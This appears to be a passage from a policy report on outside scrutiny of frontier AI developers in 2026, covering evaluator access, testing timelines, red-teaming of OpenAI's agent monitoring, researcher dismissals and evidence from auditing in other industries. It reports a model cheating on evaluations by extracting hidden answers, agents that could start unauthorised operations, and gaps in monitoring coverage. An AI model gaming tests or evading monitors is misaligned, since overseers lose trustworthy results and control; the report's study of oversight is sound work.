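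The developer decides how much access a tester gets. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), testers often get only the access a customer would have, which lets them send questions to the model and receive answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Deeper access also takes up company staff's time and creates a small risk of leaks.

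METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 illustrates why depth of access matters. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure. More days of testing would not have settled which to use. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and this helped. Apollo Research (2026) explains that evaluators also rely on this reasoning to notice when a model suspects it is being tested. Developers share it voluntarily.

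METR and Transluce, another nonprofit, take no payment from OpenAI for their work inside the company, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. Funders committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for future access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledged that the need for good relations with companies had affected the evaluators' judgment calls. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to their conclusions.

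Publication terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said they checked only for confidential information and that their review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The table compares these terms with others from 2026.

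| Work | What the evaluators could see | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Model, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning | Had to approve the report |
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5 | Model | Could review and edit the text |
| METR on four developers' internal models | Best internal models, raw reasoning, confidential information | Could redact or withdraw, but not veto the report |
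| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, approved staff | Can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |

The last two arrangements began with an announcement on 16 November. In September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its own access is not comparable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects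 to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the programme also helps OpenAI meet its commitment to independent assessments under the White House agreement.

### Whether faster releases shorten the tests

If companies release models more often, outsiders will probably get less time to test each one. The best-known evidence is a 2025 Financial Times report, quoted in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for evaluations that had previously taken weeks or months.

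But OpenAI had not yet sped up its releases and was still bringing out a flagship model roughly every four months, as it had in 2024. Later in 2025, METR got four weeks with GPT-5. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that METR's access began on 10 July, that its active work took three weeks and that OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Competition may still have led OpenAI to cut the earlier tests, but the frequency of its releases doesn't explain the change.

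The next table collects the periods that evaluators have documented. It includes work that no release depended on.

| Subject | Evaluator | Time | Before a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, July to August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks' notice, 3 weeks' work | Yes |
| Four developers' internal models, February to March 2026 | METR | 4 weeks | No |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, early 2026 | METR | 3 weeks | No |
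| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | 6 days on site | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | 3 weeks | No |
| AI research at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR | About 11 weeks | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Yes |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 just met that minimum, while the ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5 were half of it. Releases had become more frequent between the two. GPT-5 came 113 days after o3, OpenAI's previous flagship, and METR had GPT-5 for about a quarter of that time. The system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are 60 days apart, and ten business days is a little under a quarter of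 that.

This is consistent with testing taking up a fixed share of a shrinking development cycle. But there are only two observations, from different companies, and in the second METR was asking the narrower question of how much Claude Opus 5.5 might accelerate AI research. Until developers publish the dates on which one evaluator gained and lost access to each of their successive models, we can't tell whether faster releases generally shorten tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* did find that testers rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch.

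A shortage of evaluators may matter as much as a shortage of testing days. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organization had struggled to hire enough researchers despite having the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If the number of models doubles and the staff doesn't grow, an evaluator can give each model only half as much attention, even if the developer grants the same number of days.

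Evaluators can hand some of the work to AI agents, but the investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that this lowered its quality. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they relied heavily on agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Deeper access can make the problem worse by giving evaluators more to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compared METR's six people at Anthropic with the larger resident teams that examine big banks, and concluded that much would go unreviewed.

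### Testing that no release waits for

Most rows in the table describe work that could not have delayed a release, because no release depended on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered the best models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. This kind of review may be the only outside examination of models that stay inside a company.

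Testing can also continue after release. CAISI had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released product. It found two new security flaws and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Tests before release can't cover abilities that a model gains afterwards. UK AISI argues for testing throughout a model's life, including when a developer connects it to new tools or when outside research reveals new ways to use it.

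Reviews of company documents follow a similar timetable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and finished a report on the model's potential for sabotage on 11 February. METR published its review of an unredacted version on 12 March, five weeks after customers got the model.

When outside scrutiny isn't tied to a release date, it doesn't delay the release, which removes a hurried company's main reason to refuse it. But the evaluator then can't prevent harm from a model already in use and can only help the developer fix or withdraw it. A company can also hold back a model on its own evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The article doesn't mention an outside test as the cause.

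### Three weeks inside OpenAI

One of the deepest examinations was of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. One employee each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the evaluators had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The evaluators reported gaps in the system's coverage, and OpenAI was extending the system while they worked.

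OpenAI protected its secrets closely. Its staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They had no independent right to disclose what it removed.

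The summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and described the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI therefore learned of the gaps long before the public did, which is sensible when describing them could help someone evade the monitoring. The confidential report was probably more useful for safety inside OpenAI than the public summary. Anyone using the summary to decide whether to trust the company was reading an assessment of a system that had since changed.

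### The dismissal of three safety researchers

An outside evaluator working inside a company depends on employees to explain what the evaluator is looking at. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, without saying what else it involved.

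The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The three also wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that communications about their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak freely.

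Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never saw it. Either way, confidentiality conflicts with scrutiny. If the researchers did mishandle secrets, contact with evaluators creates the risk of leaks that developers fear. If they did not, an employee can lose a job for doing what an investigation requires. Other employees don't know which is true, so the cautious ones may tell evaluators less.

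Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to stop working with METR. That has not happened, since METR was among the four assessors in November. But OpenAI acknowledged that its first METR assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, and it placed formal limits on conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The team also can't publish information it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

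Clear rules could protect employees, who would know what they may say. But the same rules make it harder for an evaluator to learn about things the company would rather not disclose. Apollo Research can publicly report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, which reduces this problem, but only if an employee was willing to talk.

### How far confidential scrutiny can replace publication

As described in the first section, Anthropic argues for deep access on the grounds that evaluators can see what the public can't and report their conclusions. METR's early November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a good test of this argument. METR reported that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck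 that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the finding that matters most for forecasting.

Even so, the public learned more from the deep investigation than from the test before release. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more and reported that Anthropic's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. The statement about a doubling could still have been correct, because METR's figure covers all causes of the acceleration, not only AI. The new estimate drew partly on internal models that outsiders had not seen, which is evidence that confidential access provided information that public tests could not.

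METR's published conclusions concern the size and cause of the speedup, so a rival probably could not infer from them how Anthropic had achieved it. But a rival could conclude that using AI to do AI research works and that no obvious obstacle lies ahead. Charnock and colleagues feared that this kind of fact might make competitors speed up. Confidential scrutiny therefore protected Anthropic's methods but did not keep its progress secret. The leading rivals may have learned little, since OpenAI had described similar acceleration in its own work. The report was probably more surprising to governments and to developers further behind.

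An evaluator can reveal less about each company by reporting on several together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that agents inside the four developers could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations in early 2026, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. This gives rivals few clues about who is ahead, but it prevents customers from rewarding the safest company.

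UK AISI has published results both with and without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported on five models under colour names, so readers could see the range of results but not whose models they were. That November it and its American counterpart published a joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after the model's release. A government tester can also give its findings to ministers and security officials without publishing them, so it has less need than a nonprofit to make them public. But customers and independent researchers then see only what the institute and the developer choose to release.

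Transluce's agreement with OpenAI makes an even sharper distinction between who receives which findings. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those on at least one internal-only model, while the public will receive only the results on released models. Reporting to the committee could be a good substitute for publication if the committee acts on the findings, but it doesn't help outsiders find out whether the committee has acted. Outsiders also have the fewest other sources of information about unreleased models.

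How far readers can trust a redacted report depends largely on whether the evaluators can say what was removed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on the Hugging Face incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader who trusts the investigators can rely on those conclusions without seeing the missing evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy disagreed, arguing that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome finding by refusing later access. The objection is reasonable, though OpenAI did allow a report that Korbak credits with revealing the scale of the incident. OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI's own investigation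 and repairs were out of scope, so the statement about redactions does not cover them.

Confidential scrutiny also gives attackers another place to look for developers' secrets. METR has held non-public information from four competing developers, which makes it an attractive target. It reported two security incidents in August 2026, one of which was the theft of a key for using public models, and believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores how cryptography and special hardware could protect each side's information from the other. If such methods worked well enough, developers would have less reason to limit access.

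### Why comparing developers' safety records is misleading

Comparing accident rates between developers that admit outside evaluators and those that don't would provide only weak evidence about the effect of scrutiny, because developers choose whether to admit anyone. A company that already takes safety seriously has less to hide and may be more willing to let evaluators in. If so, its better record would reflect its earlier habits as much as anything the evaluators did.

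The bias can also run the other way. Evaluators find problems that would otherwise stay hidden, so a company that lets them in may appear to have more incidents. Incidents can also prompt scrutiny, as when OpenAI invited METR to investigate after the Hugging Face incident. Comparing OpenAI before and after that investigation wouldn't solve the problem, because an unusually bad summer would probably have been followed by a quieter autumn anyway.

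Selection can also happen during a study. Each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn without the public knowing until it approved the use of its confidential information. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave. All four stayed, but if a future report offers the same option, readers could not tell whether a missing company never joined or left after seeing its results.

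A stronger test would have evaluators examine a random selection of one company's training runs or internal projects, then compare later problems in the examined and unexamined groups under the same monitoring. Developers would have to give up control over what outsiders see, which none of the agreements described here requires. Transluce has made a more modest promise to report which of its requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined.

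## Field evidence from science and other industries

Researchers can't yet tell whether competition makes AI developers less careful, because there are only a few developers and each chooses how fast to release models and which outsiders to give access. Other industries have thousands of similar firms, and sometimes chance or a government decides which of them face a rival, an independent auditor or a public grade. Economists have used these cases to study laboratories, garages, factories, restaurants and hospitals. Only the factory study was a randomised trial, so the conclusions of the others depend more on assumptions about what else differed between the firms.

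### Scientists racing to publish a protein's structure

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied whether scientists do worse work when they fear that someone else will publish first. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, often by firing X-rays at crystals of them, and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the structure and how well the structure fits the data. So Hill and Stein could measure speed and quality separately for 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how safe an AI model is.

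Hill and Stein counted a race whenever a second team had already deposited a structure of the same or a closely similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public. About 8% of structures from ordinary laboratories met this test. Because scientists respond to rivals they fear even when those rivals don't exist, Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each protein would attract, using facts known in advance, such as the organism it came from. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to end up in a race than those at the 10th.

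Because important proteins might be harder to solve, Hill and Stein used structural-genomics groups as a comparison. These publicly funded teams aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They have less reason to race, and they publish only 19% of their structures in journals, compared with 83% for other laboratories. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how work on important proteins differed from work on unimportant ones.

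| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from collecting data to depositing | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to study, it should fall equally in both groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference to competition, and consider it a cautious estimate of competition's effect because the structural-genomics groups may also race a little.

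Teams that actually ended up in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their structures were almost exactly as good, which fits less neatly with the other results. Hill and Stein argue that the races they could observe are a poor guide to the competition scientists expected. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more rivals, with proteins from other organisms. The human ones took about two months less and scored 0.2 standard deviations lower on quality. This supports their explanation only if nothing else about human proteins lowers their scores.

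They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Those told that a rival was almost certainly working on it expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group planned only slightly fewer precautions, scoring 3.4% lower across six kinds. The answers are hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the scientists invited replied. Still, they suggest that people can speed up a great deal without dropping many precautions, although the survey did not measure how thoroughly they would carry them out.

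On average, survey respondents put the chance that another team was working on a very similar project at 57% for a project of medium importance and 72% for an important one. Both figures are far above the 8% of structures that were in observed races. The comparison is rough because the archive reveals only rivals who nearly finished, but some scientists may be hurrying to beat rivals who don't exist. A public register of projects would let those scientists slow down, but it would give scientists with real rivals more reason to hurry. AI developers already know who their rivals are, so disclosure could correct only their beliefs about how close those rivals are.

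The penalty for coming second in this field is moderate. Second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). This corresponds to fairly low enmity in the race models, yet scientists still seem to rush. An AI company might also rush, even if it expected to keep most of its customers after coming second.

Later teams made up about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. They usually had to repeat the whole experiment, so Hill and Stein put the cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, assuming $120,000 per structure. Software companies also fix faults after release, often much more cheaply, but neither kind of repair is possible after a catastrophe.

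### Inspectors who compete for customers

Competition can also affect the people who are supposed to catch careless work. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test. Drivers want to pass, and a garage earns far more from their future repairs than from the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 and found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year.

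The researchers counted each testing station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates for cars of the same model, age and mileage. The average pass rate was 93%, and each additional rival raised it by 0.089 percentage points. At that rate, about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

To check whether competition was responsible, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that test only the vehicles of organisations such as police forces and electricity companies. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighbour instead of rising. The fall suggests that crowded areas differ in ways the comparison did not capture.

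A change in the testing rules provides better evidence. Mechanics can erase a car's fault codes before a test, and the rules make this easier on cars from model year 2000 or earlier. An extra rival raised the pass rate of these older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Bennett and colleagues cautioned that their results do not definitively establish cause, because garages choose where to open. But the difference between older and newer cars suggests that making a test harder to manipulate can protect inspection from competition. New garages also responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, which is a reason to watch evaluators that are still looking for their first clients.

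*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile. The government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area, and let new competitors into 13 local markets. Barahona and colleagues followed the same cars at the same stations before and after a rival arrived. The pass rate on emissions tests rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations rejected about half as many cars. The rise began about six months before the rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted a reputation for easy passes before it arrived.

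Most of the change came when a market went from one firm to two, and further competitors added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had several garages to choose from. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many stations, they found almost no effect. The exact size of the Chilean effect is less certain, because the estimate is smaller and noisier when the model doesn't include a separate time trend for each station.

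Enforcement did not prevent the leniency, even though officials made weekly unannounced visits and could cancel a station's contract. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single inspection firm, or assigning drivers to particular stations.

For AI, this suggests that adding evaluators could weaken scrutiny if developers choose among them. Evaluators are already scarce, so the better remedy is to take that choice away from developers. The comparison fits nonprofits such as METR less well, because they have no sales to lose, though they still depend on developers for access.

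### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when firms can no longer choose their own auditors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

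In a two-year trial, the researchers changed the auditing arrangement for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had other people check their work. The auditors then reported more truthfully, falsely declaring a much smaller share of factories compliant. The factories also polluted less.

The trial assigned factories to the new system at random, so the result cannot be due to cleaner factories choosing more honest auditors. The record on AI developers lacks such a comparison. However, the trial changed several things at once, so it does not show whether independent payment would work without the checks, or whether randomly assigning auditors would work without either. Honest reports also might not have reduced pollution if the factories had not expected the regulator to use them.

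In Bova and colleagues' model of private AI inspectors, the best payment scheme required the government to find out what an inspector had missed. The Gujarat checks supplied that kind of information without waiting for an accident. A second team could do something similar for AI by repeating part of an evaluation on the same model with the same access. This would work well for checking the result of a defined test, such as whether a model can break into a simulated network, but much less well for checking a judgment that a model will behave well in untested situations.

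A central fund could also pay AI evaluators and assign them to developers. But Gujarat had enough auditors for random assignment to be practical, and only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Each would work with the same developers repeatedly, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators would be more independent if developers could not refuse the ones assigned to them.

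### Hygiene grades and surgeons' report cards

Public ratings, unlike confidential audits, let customers reward good results themselves. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain this fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

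In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader disputed the fall in illness. Without that fall, the claim that hygiene improved depends more on the inspection scores, which are weaker evidence because an inspector may hesitate to give a low grade that will drive customers away. The New York and Gujarat studies show that inspectors sometimes adjust their results to suit the firms they inspect, although the inspectors in those studies worked for private businesses.

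In a later paper, *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) examined whether reputation alone had kept restaurants clean. Reputation helped more where customers came back often. Restaurants in tourist areas tended to be dirtier, as Jin and Leslie explained in *Choices*, and franchised branches tended to rely on their chain's reputation without doing their full share to maintain it. Grades improved hygiene beyond what reputation had achieved. AI companies have many returning customers, so reputation should work fairly well for faults those customers notice, but less well for faults few of them would ever detect.

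Report cards on heart surgery had a less encouraging result. New York and Pennsylvania published them for bypass operations in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) investigated whether they led doctors and hospitals to turn patients away. Surgeons can lower their death rates by avoiding the most difficult cases, because the rates depend partly on how ill the patients are and statistical adjustments for this are imperfect.

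Using national data on elderly patients, Dranove and colleagues found that providers did avoid difficult patients. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. On balance, however, hospitals used more resources and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards reduced welfare, at least in the short run. Later work by Chen and Meinecke also found both patient selection and improvements in quality when results were public, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012).

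The results most likely differ because restaurants and surgeons had different ways to improve their ratings. A restaurant inspector looks directly at the kitchen, so the obvious way to get a better grade is to clean it. A surgeon can get a better score by operating more skilfully or by choosing healthier patients. Ratings of AI developers could have either effect. A grade for specific precautions, such as whether a company monitors all its internal agents, resembles a hygiene grade, while a grade based on the number of incidents resembles a surgeon's death rate, because a company could improve it by looking less hard for incidents.

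Developers can also choose which models evaluators rate. If a rating covered only released models, a developer could protect its score by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. Rating internal models too would remove this incentive, but it would require much deeper access than most evaluators have.

When ratings are voluntary, a missing rating can also be an unreliable sign of poor quality. Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant grades voluntary in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues report that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a published grade. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to publish. Bederson and colleagues think that some of the best restaurants stayed silent to show that they did not need the grade. If AI companies behave similarly, customers can't reliably infer poor safety from a missing safety report,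 so they can't put much pressure on the companies that publish least. Making the reports compulsory would avoid this problem.

### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

Competition pushed firms in these industries towards whatever their customers noticed and wanted. Hygiene grades were effective because restaurants competed for diners who wanted clean food, whereas inspections became lenient because the firms doing them competed for drivers who wanted to pass. An AI developer's customers want a reliable product, so comparable public tests could lead developers to compete on reliability. But when evaluators depend on developers for work or access, the developers are in the drivers' position, and competition among evaluators is more likely to reward leniency.

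Catastrophic risk resembles car exhaust more than restaurant hygiene, because most of the harm falls on people other than the customer. A driver who gets a false pass breathes only a tiny part of the extra pollution. In the Chilean study, competition made stations more lenient about both safety and emissions, which are checked in the same inspection. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20%, although this estimate is imprecise and loses statistical significance after two years. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents, and they suggest that drivers repaired dangerous faults or drove more carefully because they cared about their own safety. This supports the earlier point that customers mostly reward the kinds of safety that affect them.

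The small number of AI developers also limits the comparison. One garage among thousands in a state can change its conduct without affecting the others, but a leading AI company's disclosures may change what all its rivals do. A trial that applied a new disclosure rule to half of the developers would also affect the other half, so the difference between the two groups would not measure the rule's full effect. Even without this problem, half a dozen companies are too few for random assignment to even out their other differences.

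Finally, researchers in these industries could measure the outcome soon and often. A car produces exhaust every day, and a hospital soon learns whether a patient has survived an operation. Nobody can count catastrophes after each release of an AI model and reward the developers that cause the fewest. Ratings would have to depend on precautions and test results, so a firm could improve its rating without becoming safer. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when one state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. AI evaluators face the same risk, which is a reason to replace their secret tests often, even though this makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

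## Laws, agreements and proposals that set pace, disclosure and scrutiny together

By December 2026, leading AI developers had legal duties to publish some safety information and had promised to let outsiders check their safeguards. No American or European rule directly limited how fast they could develop models, although several proposals would do so. The table compares the main arrangements and proposals.

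| | Release pace | Capability disclosure | External scrutiny | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Left free | Left free | An auditor the company chooses | The company's board |
| California's SB 53 | Left free | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Companies report any outside testing but need not arrange it | The public and a state office |
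| EU code of practice | Time for testing, but no speed limit | Detailed reports to officials, summaries for the public | Outside evaluators for many of the riskiest models | The EU's AI Office and, in part, the public |
| US testing before release | Free on paper, less so in practice | Left free | Government testers | The US government |
| Amodei's plan | A waiting period and a power to block models | Mainly to regulators | Compulsory tests and embedded evaluators | Regulators and evaluators |
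| AI 2040 plan | An international limit | Almost all research | Anyone who wants to look | Everyone |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

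*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits that the signatories promised. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and must make sure the company fixes any problems.

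The accord increases external scrutiny but leaves release pace and public disclosure to the companies. Auditors report to the board committee, nobody has to publish their findings, and there are no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). Audits might make developers more careful, but in Gan's model they do not slow a race.

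The accord is vague even about scrutiny. Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that it doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope that leaves out major risks. Schellman sells this kind of assessment and could gain from stricter qualifications. But the Gujarat trial gives independent grounds for concern, since auditors there reported more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them and others checked their work.

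On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that by 31 December they would each form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place a month later, so companies may hire their auditors before the standards exist. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

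It is too early to know whether the accord has made anyone safer. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that OpenAI set up its November assessment programme partly to meet the commitment, but that both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised independent evaluation before they signed. The accord's political effect is clearer, because companies can less easily dismiss outside evaluation as a partisan demand now that the president has signed it. Administration officials had distrusted many evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development.

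### What California and the European Union make developers disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

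| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework and, at each release, a report that summarises assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What only authorities get | Summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months | The full framework and a detailed report on each model |
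| Serious incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a developer may keep from the public | Trade secrets and details that could endanger security | Commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken safeguards |
| Outside testing | Not compulsory | Expected, unless a comparable model is already known to be safe enough or no qualified evaluator is available |
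| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These rules increase disclosure by every large developer, so a company that publishes its risk assessments no longer does so alone. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes a similar point about the AI Act, which raises the minimum standard of safety practice without requiring rivals to negotiate one. A missing report also becomes informative, because it may violate SB 53. Under a voluntary system, a careful company may have its own reasons not to publish, as some of Arizona's best restaurants did.

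SB 53 also partly addresses the redaction problem. A developer that removes information from a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the full version for five years. This lets investigators find the removed information later, although readers of the published document still can't see it.

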